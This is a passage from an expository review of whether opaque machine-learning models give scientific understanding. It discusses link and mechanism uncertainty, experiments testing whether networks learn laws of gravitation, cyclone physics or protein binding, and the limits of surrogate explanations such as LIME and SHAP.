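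In Sullivan's view, the usual obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to its target. Schelling's model was fully transparent, but it gave only a how-possibly explanation until researchers had evidence that preferences affected where people moved.

### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque but whose links to their targets differ in strength.

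The strongest link is in a network that Esteva and colleagues published in 2017, which distinguishes photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of healthy moles. They reported that it outperformed dermatologists at this task. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, and they mainly use appearance to decide whether to investigate further. Sullivan concludes that the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, and may reveal visual signs that nobody had noticed. This understanding is limited in scope because the researchers trained the network mostly on white skin.

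This evidence shows that a mole's appearance is a good guide to cancer, but not that the network uses the right aspects of a photograph. If doctors tended to put a ruler next to the moles that worried them, a network could learn to associate rulers with cancer. The evidence also concerns diagnosis, and a doctor who can explain why a mole needs a biopsy may still not know why the patient got cancer.

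The link is weaker for Deep Patient, a network built at Mount Sinai in New York to predict disease from medical records. The researchers trained it on the records of more than 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214, using their records up to 2013 to predict which of 78 conditions doctors would diagnose in 2014. It increased predictive accuracy by 15 per cent and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. One of its makers, Joel Dudley, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work".

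Medical knowledge supports part of this link, since the researchers used it to choose and prepare the data. They left out HIV, for example, because infection depends so much on behaviour. But the network had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers hypothesised that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the fact that a patient was tested gives little information about them. This suggests that the network relies partly on which tests doctors ordered, and doctors often order a test when they already suspect the disease. Sullivan therefore treats the network's patterns as hypotheses about disease, which researchers could check with clinical trials or by following patients over many years.

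The third network has the weakest link to the phenomenon it models. Wang and Kosinski (2018) trained it on photographs of white Americans from dating websites, where users had stated their sexual orientation. Given five photographs of each of two people, one gay and one straight, it picked out the gay person 91 per cent of the time for men and 83 per cent for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that exposure to certain hormones before birth affects both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

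The researchers themselves say, however, that many of the features the network used were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles. These have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Sullivan adds that other research counts against the theory, and that the study treats orientation as fixed and binary. The network may show that such photographs can be used to predict what people say about their orientation, but it does not help anyone understand why people differ in orientation. Sullivan thinks that an equally opaque network could have helped if there had been good independent evidence connecting orientation with facial structure.

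### Does the model itself have to make sense?

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that link uncertainty matters, but deny that the three cases show that opacity is harmless. The networks are equally opaque, so comparing them cannot show what would happen if one were less opaque. Similarly, a gardener who gives three plots the same amount of water but different amounts of fertiliser can find out that fertiliser affects growth, but cannot conclude that water has no effect.

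Räz and Beisbart also reject the comparison with factorials. A programmer who does not know how a computer calculates 7! still knows exactly what it is calculating, but nobody can say in general what a network that recognises handwritten digits is calculating without running it. Even if the images are only 28 pixels square and every pixel is black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible images, and researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them.

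Räz and Beisbart's main argument is that nobody fully understands why neural networks work so well on new examples. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which the kinds of network that learn to classify real images could also learn random labels for them. So a perfect fit to the training data does not show that a network has found a pattern, and a network that also does well on a test may have found the wrong one. Räz and Beisbart conclude that until we know why a network succeeds, we cannot use it to explain the phenomenon.

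Räz and Beisbart allow that networks can give objectual understanding, which means understanding a subject by seeing how things in it are connected, even if only by correlation. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) adopts their definition and separates this kind of understanding from explanatory understanding, which Räz and Beisbart think is missing. They point out, for example, that Deep Patient shows how it is possible to *predict* schizophrenia, whereas a how-possibly explanation in the usual sense would describe how someone could *develop* it.

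This last criticism seems right, and it means that networks often explain less than Schelling's board, which at least contains a possible cause. On opacity, Sullivan can reply that a network's reliance on a misleading feature is a case of link uncertainty. People clearly do not need to know every weight, but researchers have to learn something about the network to discover which features it relies on, so reducing link uncertainty can require reducing opacity. Sullivan seems to grant this in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, writing that it often matters which features a network relies on, and that the question is how much detail people need.

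Some of the understanding may also come from outside the learned model. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosopher Helen Meskhidze argues that cosmologists gain understanding from machine learning when they use it alongside ordinary simulations of the universe, and that one should judge the whole method rather than the learned model alone.

### Networks as toy models

More basically, a network might be unable to give understanding because it does not represent anything. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan answers that networks used in science work the same way as toy models such as Schelling's board. The networks are far more complicated, but they too are full of idealisations and look nothing like their targets.

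Sullivan finds idealisations at every stage of building and using a neural network. Modellers may alter the data before training. Training may end at a solution that is better than all similar ones but not the best possible. The finished network may use reliable substitutes for causes, and people may then apply it to cases unlike those it learned from. People therefore choose some of a network's simplifications, though not most of them.

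Another of Sullivan's examples is that the simplest networks, in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, assume that their inputs are causally independent. This is doubtful, because such a network can respond to combinations of inputs and fit data in which the inputs affect one another. It doesn't represent how they affect one another, but that omission is an abstraction, not an idealisation.

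Sullivan explains how a model so unlike its target can represent it by using Nguyen's account, on which a model represents a target if people have a rule for translating facts about the model into true claims about the target. For example, people can learn what Barack Obama looks like from a photograph with inverted colours if they know the colours are inverted. In Schelling's model, segregation is nearly inevitable, which translates into the weaker claim that cities whose residents have such preferences are susceptible to segregation. For the melanoma network, researchers first use another method to find out which visual features influenced the network most, and then translate this into the claim that those features may indicate melanoma.

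Michael Tamir and Elay Shech suggested that preparing the melanoma photographs for the network, which takes images 299 pixels square, could make them worse representations of moles. Sullivan replies that resizing an image, like inverting its colours, only requires a different translation rule. But an inversion can be undone, while shrinking a photograph from 3,000 pixels across to 299 merges about a hundred pixels into one, and no rule can recover a detail a few pixels wide. The small image can still represent the mole's overall shape and colour, which may be all a doctor needs.

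A bigger problem is finding the rule for interpreting a trained network. People can interpret the inverted photograph because they know how it was made, but they have to discover the network's rule. Sullivan admits that opacity may start to matter here. Readers who reject Nguyen's account can instead ask whether the network's idealisations fail, although Sullivan leaves open what counts as failure.

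### What the data are about

In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Tamir and Shech agree with Sullivan that some details of a model are irrelevant, like the colour of the ink on a map. They argue that other details, such as how the stations on an underground map are connected, differ in kind because they can matter to the target. Sullivan replies that relevance always depends on what someone wants to understand. The programming language a network is written in is irrelevant to understanding skin cancer, but an engineer may need to know it when the program crashes.

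Tamir and Shech also divide link uncertainty into two kinds. In the first, it is uncertain whether a network has any empirical connection to its target. In the second, the connection is real, but the data may not represent what the researchers are interested in. Sullivan's example of the second kind is a network that predicted very accurately which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, but rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They did die less often, because hospitals already had treatment plans for them. The researchers also wanted help in planning treatment, and for that the rating was dangerously misleading.

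Tamir and Shech propose that using a network helps people understand the relationships between features represented in its data. They think it inappropriate to expect a network also to explain why one feature predicts another. Sullivan objects that this would mean people understand the model, when scientists usually want to understand the world. Sullivan thinks a network can lead scientists to an explanation of the world, but they need outside evidence to support that explanation.

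The two positions are close in practice, since neither treats the network's output as evidence of a cause. On either view, a researcher who noticed the odd result about asthma should find out how the hospital treats its patients. Sullivan's formulation fits that researcher better because it includes what the researcher then learns about the hospital.

### Mechanism uncertainty

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026), Jensen argues that Sullivan overstates how much networks explain, and that "link uncertainty" is the wrong name for what is missing. A network has a firm basis in data, but scientists do not know which causal mechanisms produce the dependences it has found. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty, and therefore compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe how a phenomenon behaves without giving a mechanism.

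Physics has a famous example. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths of the four visible lines of hydrogen, in nanometres, fit the formula

364.5 × n²/(n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6.

The formula gives 656, 486, 434 and 410, and for n = 7 it gives 397, which is also a line of hydrogen. So there was good evidence that the formula was right about hydrogen, but nobody knew why until Bohr proposed a mechanism in 1913, which was itself partly wrong. Schelling's board, by contrast, at first had a clear mechanism but no evidence that it operated in real cities.

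Jensen's term fits the pneumonia network better than Sullivan's does, because the dependence on asthma was real and the missing fact was that treatment produced it. Jensen's term also explains why the melanoma network can help with diagnosis without showing what causes melanoma. But link uncertainty remains, because the pattern that Wang and Kosinski found on dating websites might not hold for photographs taken elsewhere, whatever produces it. A scientist can be uncertain about how far a pattern extends, its mechanism, or both.

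In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) also compare machine-learned models to phenomenological ones. They argue that people build such models with little regard for the theories of the science in question, which affects how easily a method can move from one science to another. The makers of the melanoma network, for example, adapted Inception-v3, a general-purpose image network. Deep Patient depended more on medical knowledge, at least in the choice and preparation of its data. In *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, Norelli, Votsis and Williamson (2025) argue that data can yield theoretically grounded models, so a model that at first merely fits the data may later gain a theoretical basis.

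In a draft book, *The Modelling Structure of AI-Based Science* (2026), Ratti, Ladyman and Termine treat machine-learned models as technical artefacts and describe them at five levels of abstraction meant to capture what the models can represent. Such an approach could settle some of the disagreement. The melanoma network is both a long list of weights and a classifier of moles, and the classifier can represent something about moles even if no single weight does.

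### Potochnik's conditions and the pneumonia network

Potochnik's conditions for understanding apply to a person who grasps a causal pattern, so the conditions can show what a doctor might understand by using the pneumonia network. None of the papers discussed here applies them this way, and the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 per cent of pneumonia patients without asthma die. If patients with asthma received the same care, 15 per cent of them would die, but the hospital sends them straight to intensive care, and only 5 per cent die.

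1. **Grasping a causal pattern and its scope.** A doctor who sees only the network's risk scores does not grasp any pattern. By changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in otherwise identical records, the doctor can discover that asthma lowers the predicted risk. But to know that this reflects a cause, and that it holds only where patients with asthma get special care, the doctor has to know about the hospital.
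2. **The phenomenon embodies the pattern.** The hospital's patients do meet this condition, because having asthma gets them treatment that more than makes up for the danger.
3. **The pattern is the one the person is asking about.** It explains why so few patients with asthma died. It does not tell a doctor which patients can safely go home, because going home would take away the treatment that protected them.

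The doctor can therefore understand one thing with the network's help and be badly wrong about another. Räz and Beisbart are right that the doctor has to learn how the network's predictions depend on asthma. Sullivan is also right that the doctor does not have to understand its weights, and that the rest of the evidence has to come from outside the network.

### Can a network understand?

Freeborn asks whether the network itself can understand anything. To avoid requiring human psychology, Freeborn proposes a deliberately thin notion, on which a system understands some property of a target if:

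- it contains an internal model adequate for the purpose;
- the model tracks the property without merely memorising examples;
- fixed rules connect the model to the target, such as those that turn an image into numbers and the output back into a diagnosis;
- the system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn's clearest example is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For instance, 110 + 5 gives 2. Freeborn trained the network on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised a table. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent.

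Nanda and colleagues had worked out in 2023 what a similar network was doing. It treats numbers as rotations. To add 110 and 5, one can turn through 110/113 of a circle and then another 5/113, which ends 2/113 past the starting point. For each possible answer y to a + b, one can then calculate

cos(2πk(a + b − y)/113),

where k is a whole number that sets the size of the turns. This is 1 for the right answer and less for every other. With k = 1, an answer that is too high by one scores 0.998, so the network combines several values of k to make the right answer stand out. Freeborn's network showed signs of a similarly simple structure.

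Freeborn distinguishes understanding from memorising by compression. A full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits on one line. The argument depends on the network's behaviour being simple, because the network itself, with roughly 400,000 weights, is not a shorter description than the table. As evidence of this simplicity, Freeborn shows that the network's scores are made up largely of a few regular waves.

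The criteria are lenient in other cases. Freeborn trained another network on a formula whose value is zero on the surface of a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. The surface where the network's output is zero also had exactly one hole, and Freeborn counts this as understanding that the torus has one. But a separate program counted the holes, so the conclusion depends on treating that program as part of the system.

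Freeborn thinks that networks usually have a "fractured" understanding, which falls short of a scientific ideal in three ways. They do not derive what they have learned from something more fundamental, their internal variables seldom match the natural ones for the subject, and they tend to use many local rules where a scientist would look for a few general ones. Two networks that Freeborn trained on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars illustrate the mismatch in variables. The first learned to match dates with positions in the sky and could fill in the gaps between observations, but it had no variable for the shape of the orbit. Freeborn built elliptical orbits into the second, which found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687. Freeborn admits that much of this success is due to Kepler's assumptions.

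Freeborn leaves large language models aside, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether understanding language gives them an understanding of the world.

Even if a network meets all of Freeborn's criteria, the people who use it do not automatically gain its understanding. Someone could see that the addition network's answers were right without learning anything about rotations. Nanda and colleagues found the rotations by examining a network's internal workings, and their existing knowledge of modular addition helped. Scientists with no theory of the phenomenon a network was trained on would find it much harder to recognise a rule in its workings, or to tell a law from a collection of local fits.

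## Experiments on whether machine-learned models capture physical laws

A network can predict well without containing anything like the law behind its data. The two-unit network for a falling ball gives roughly the right distances for the first three seconds, so more tests of that length would hardly show what is wrong with it. Researchers can instead change the conditions, for example by letting the ball fall for longer, or check a quantity that follows from the law but that a well-fitted network may get wrong, such as the ball's acceleration. The law gives a constant acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, but in the network it is zero except at the moment when the speed jumps.

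### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Kepler's ellipses describe where planets go. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a planet and its star,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The ellipses follow from this law, and so do many other things, such as the tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would also pick up the law.

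The researchers used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets and wrote each as a sequence of positions, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. After training, the network's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stand still.

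The researchers then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is the way it tends to extrapolate from a few examples. In one of their simpler cases, a walker starts at the left end of a row of five squares, so the moves "right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second square. Anyone who keeps track of the square will treat these two sequences alike in any new task. To probe a network trained on such sequences, the researchers assigned each square a 0 or a 1 at random, retrained the network on 100 examples and checked whether it gave the same number to sequences ending on the same square. They repeated this with 100 random assignments. The transformer scored 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, although the next move it rated most likely was always legal.

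The masses, relative positions and velocities in a planetary system together determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained on orbits and retrained it on 100 small datasets computed from these quantities. It often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for very similar ones.

They also retrained it to predict forces. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on about 10,000 simulated systems and described its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. When the researchers instead started from the true masses and positions and predicted each force from the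 two most similar known cases, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

That comparison favours the second method, which was given the planets' masses. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network could not infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses do noticeably affect their motion, and got F ∝ m₁e^(−r), which is still wrong. Missing masses also cannot explain the failure on our own solar system, because the researchers had scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the five different ones show that no simple law fitted the predictions, not that the network contained five laws.

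A network can also have learned something useful despite a low score on the probe. In the same paper, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello did no better on the probe than an untrained network at treating identical boards alike. But when the researchers retrained both to identify which player had more pieces, the transformer was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the network that had started untrained.

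Vafa and colleagues gave a similar force problem to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a different result by changing how they trained the network. The original experiment treated the 7,000 coordinate values as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn from the data which were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. They represented the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

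The researchers also varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100, they could read the length and width of the ellipse off the network's internal values almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they could read off the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well.

A little mechanics shows why two positions might have this effect. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt the time between positions, then to a good approximation

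next position = 2 × current position − previous position + aΔt².

Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. The network therefore needs something equivalent to a, the gravitational force divided by the planet's mass. For example, a planet might follow a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star of mass M at the origin, in units where GM = 1, with Δt = 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0), it was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places. But with 100 positions, the network can continue the curve without calculating any force.

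The Newtonian network predicted less accurately over long stretches than the network that fitted ellipses, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Choosing the better predictor would therefore have meant choosing the network without the force law. Its ellipses are still good enough to predict where Mars will be next year, but not to work out what would happen if another star passed nearby.

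The new experiment was also easier because all its orbits were around stars of the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the mass. Two positions would not be enough if the mass varied, since a planet that starts the same way curves more sharply around a heavier star. The network had to learn how gravity depends on distance, but not on mass. Liu and colleagues looked for the force because they already knew it mattered. A quantity that people can read off a network's internal values does not always affect its predictions, which is why Vafa and colleagues had preferred to retrain their network on new questions. The two teams' results are compatible because they used different tests.

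Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, conclude from the orbit study that examining a trained network means interpreting "the *model*, not the *world*", and that people have to encourage a model to represent mechanisms during training. They cite similar problems in biology, where networks trained on gene activity in single cells seem to reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. Liu and colleagues' experiment supports the advice about training. It also shows the difficulty of following it, since the researchers chose a limit of two positions knowing that Newton's mechanics needs no more.

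Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits from Newton's law, so the orbits certainly obeyed it. The link uncertainty that Sullivan describes remained, because nobody could tell from the network's accurate predictions whether it had learned the law.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Researchers have no single formula to look for in real weather, but they can withhold the strongest storms during training. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. A gray swan is a physically possible event too rare to appear in the records.

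The researchers used a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained another version of the model after removing a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

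The control did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Both forecast the storms' growth fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the researchers started the forecasts from storms already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that they would weaken. Yet it forecast ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other versions did, so a standard test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

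Two other versions were trained on data that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They did much better on Category 5 storms there than the version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean, so FourCastNet could apply some of what it learned from storms in one ocean to another. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* applies the same idea to the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. However, FourCastNet's training data always included deep winter storms from outside the tropics, with pressures well below 988 hPa, and these did not help. Such storms get their energy differently, and their winds are less closely related to their pressure.

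Sun and colleagues also checked a physical relation directly. Above the lowest layer of air, the pressure pulling air towards the centre of a cyclone roughly balances the effects of its rotation and the Earth's:

g × dZ/dr = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on latitude. At 20 degrees north and 50 kilometres from the centre, doubling the wind from 40 to 80 metres per second requires the surface to be nearly four times as steep. Someone who knew this relation could apply it to a storm stronger than any on record. Even the version of FourCastNet trained on all the data produced forecasts that violated the relation within about 200 kilometres of the centre. That version still forecast the storms' strength fairly well, so a network can evidently do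 this without satisfying the relation.

Newer models do better in some ways. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three of them with a leading physics-based system on 178 cyclones. One model, FGN, forecast position better than the physics-based system for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. Its forecast winds were still too weak, but their relation to pressure was nearly right. The rank correlation between wind speed and pressure was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data. The training scored each variable separately, so it did not reward FGN for getting this relation right.

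This is evidence that FGN captured a pattern in cyclones, but not evidence that the pattern extends beyond its training data, which included strong storms. The correlation also shows only that stronger winds accompany lower pressure, and a model could reproduce this while giving the wrong wind for a particular pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and others in which physics-based models were still better at forecasting record-breaking extremes.

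The models' tendency to forecast cyclone winds that are too weak seems correctable. Most of these models learn from a reconstruction that itself underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that was also trained on a database of past cyclones. Its forecasts of intensity were more accurate than those of specialised physics-based models, and it has been running live since June 2025. Forecasters therefore have good reason to use such models for the kinds of storm in the training data, but need other evidence before relying on them for a storm unlike any of these.

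### Binding sites that should not bind

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict a protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule attached to it. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 per cent of such molecules correctly, compared with 38 per cent for the best earlier program. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested what four of these programs predict when the pocket no longer suits the molecule.

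Their main example was the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the 11 amino acids in contact with ATP in three ways:

- They replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what held the ATP in place.
- They replaced all of them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket.
- They replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity.

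With glycine, all four programs left the ATP in place. With phenylalanine, some of them shifted it, but it stayed in or near the full pocket, and in several predictions atoms overlapped. The third change hardly moved it. Three of the four programs gave similar results for a second protein, MEK1, which was not in their training data.

The researchers ran physical simulations of CDK2 to check what should happen. The ATP was bound 61 per cent of the time in the original pocket, 42 per cent with glycine, and never after the other two changes. So leaving the ATP in the glycine pocket was not clearly a mistake, and the evidence against the programs comes from the other two changes.

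The researchers then made the same changes to 285 proteins and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. In more than half of the cases it had previously got right, the molecule stayed in the same position. However, among predictions with high confidence scores, the share that matched the original position fell from 78 per cent to between 42 and 52 per cent. Some changes to the small molecule also affected the predictions. When the researchers made glucose bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds, one program moved it out of its pocket at once and two others did so gradually.

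Masters and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the failures. Most of these programs look up related proteins as a guide, and changing 11 amino acids hardly affects which relatives they find, so much of the input stays the same. Using relatives is sensible for natural proteins, whose relatives often bind similar molecules in similar places. It fails for deliberately altered proteins, where the answer depends on the forces between atoms.

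*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that the accuracy of cofolding programs, which predict the structure of a protein and a small molecule together, depends strongly on how similar a case is to their training data. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* tested whether a newer program, Boltz-2, could pick out the molecules that bind to a protein. It did as well as a computationally demanding physical calculation for one protein but worse than ordinary docking software for another, and it tended to succeed where the molecules resembled known ones. The earlier AlphaFold 2 predicts the protein without the small molecule. According to *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*, searches using its structures found about as many new binding molecules as searches using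 experimental structures, and the molecules were about as good.

These results would make sense if the programs have learned a good deal about which parts of natural proteins bind molecules, but much less about why. A chemist can use the programs to find where a molecule probably sits on a protein, at least if both resemble known ones. The mutation tests suggest that the programs are not reliable for predicting which changes to the protein would stop the molecule from binding.

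### Getting an equation out of a network

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered Newton's law from a network that, unlike the orbit network, was built to contain a force. They used 30 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. For each of the 465 pairs, the network calculated a quantity that served as the force between them. It then added up the forces on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number, which served as its mass, to get the acceleration. Training adjusted the masses and the force calculation together until the accelerations were right.

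The researchers then used symbolic regression on the learned forces, testing more than a hundred million formulas and scoring them for accuracy and simplicity. The best formula had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses were wrong by about 9 per cent on average, but when the researchers replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The least accurate masses were those of bodies that hardly affect any others, such as small moons.

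Nobody told the network that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, or how heavy the planets are. But Lemos and colleagues are open about how much they did supply:

- Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass
- his third law, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other
- the assumptions that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up, and that the law is the same everywhere and in every direction
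- helpful ways of writing the data, such as logarithms of distances
- a preference for simple formulas made from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division

Only one formula, for the force between two bodies, was left to find. Finding it is still an achievement, but a much smaller one than Newton's, because he also had to find the framework. The contrast with the orbit study suggests that the framework mattered more than the amount of data, since the transformer learned from millions of solar systems and this network from one.

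The data also partly depended on the law being sought, because they came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions by fitting equations of motion, including gravitation, to observations. *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) has a similar problem. It reports that a program called AI Feynman recovered the elliptical orbit of Mars from the Rudolphine tables, which Kepler had calculated using elliptical orbits. People also helped the program by transforming the angles in one experiment and limiting the range of possible formulas in another. Both studies show that a method can recover a law from data that obey it closely, but they are weaker evidence that it would find an unknown law in raw observations.

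A formula that imitates a network is a surrogate explanation, and it could match the network but still be wrong about the planets. Lemos and colleagues ruled this out for the solar system by using the formula to predict three further years of motion, which it did better than the network. They add that the formula, unlike the network, can also be applied to galaxies, but being able to calculate with it there does not show that it is right. Stars in the outer parts of galaxies move too fast for Newton's law unless there is a great deal of unseen matter, and nobody could have learned this from 30 years of data on the planets.

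## Explanations of opaque models and the scientists who use them

Lemos and colleagues found one formula that could replace their network's force calculation for every pair of bodies in the solar system. Most surrogate explanations cover much less. The most influential methods build a simple model that imitates an opaque one near a single case, such as one patient or one photograph. To learn about the world this way, a scientist needs the opaque model to match the world and the simple model to match the opaque one, and must then draw the right conclusion from the simple model.

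### Imitating a curve with a line

A car's braking distance on a dry road is roughly proportional to the square of its speed. If x is the speed as a multiple of 50 kilometres per hour, and y is the braking distance as a multiple of the distance at that speed, then y = x². Suppose a neural network has learned this curve from test drives, but nobody can read the curve off its weights. An engineer can still run the network for speeds close to 50 kilometres per hour. For x = 0.9, 1 and 1.1, it gives 0.81, 1 and 1.21. The straight line that best fits these three points is very nearly

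y = 2x − 1.

The line is much easier to interpret than the network. Near 50 kilometres per hour, going 1 per cent faster adds about 2 per cent to the braking distance. Far from that speed, the line is useless:

| Speed (multiple of 50 km/h) | Network (x²) | Line (2x − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.2 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |

A popular method called LIME works in much the same way. It makes many variants of an input, for example by hiding parts of a photograph or changing the income on a loan application, and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variants that are close to the original. LIME treats the features with the largest coefficients as the most important. The formula depends on how much the variants differ from the original. If the engineer had used speeds of 0, 1 and 2, the best line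 would have been y = 2x − 1/3, which overestimates the braking distance at 50 kilometres per hour by two-thirds.

SHAP assigns each input feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, using a rule from game theory for sharing the gains of teamwork. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra £3,000 of income on a rejected loan application.

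A surrogate can match the opaque model well and still be wrong about the world. Suppose all the test drives were on dry roads, and braking distances are 50% longer on wet ones. At x = 1.1, the real distance on a wet road is about 1.8 times the dry distance at 50 kilometres per hour. The line still gives 1.2, which is close to the network's prediction but wrong for a wet road.

### Are surrogates idealised models?

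The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", because if a surrogate always agreed with the opaque model, nobody would need the opaque model. She wants people to stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions.

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher replied that this objection would also count against scientific models, which work differently from their targets and match them imperfectly. If the ideal gas law can still give understanding of gases, a surrogate can give understanding of a network. According to Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, Fleisher's case rests on three similarities between surrogates and idealised models: both are simpler than their targets, separate the features that make a difference from those that do not, and concentrate on one causal pattern among many. The line 2x − 1 has all three features: it is simple, it contains no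 term for the colour of the car, and it shows the effect of small changes in speed.

LIME's developers tested whether an explanation could help people notice a bad model. They deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They then showed its predictions, including mistakes, to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten trusted the program at first. After the students saw which parts of the photographs LIME picked out, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

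This supports Fleisher, since the students learned something true about the program from a formula that works quite differently. However, they learned nothing new about wolves. The program's mistake was also easy to recognise, because snow is obviously not part of a wolf. A biologist who learned that a network relied on some unfamiliar gene would find it harder to tell whether that was a mistake or a discovery.

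Surrogates are easier to check than other idealised models. Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of eiders to check an optimality model, but anyone with access to a network can run it on a million new inputs and see where the surrogate goes wrong. Fleisher's argument shows that surrogates can give understanding, but whether a particular one does depends on the results of such checks.

### When a simplification deceives

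Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no reason to reject an explanation, but doubts that the leading methods pass the checks. Sullivan compares the ideal gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the national health institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The institute later removed this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. Both models contain falsehoods, but the Dutch model distorted a factor that mattered to the question people were using it to answer.

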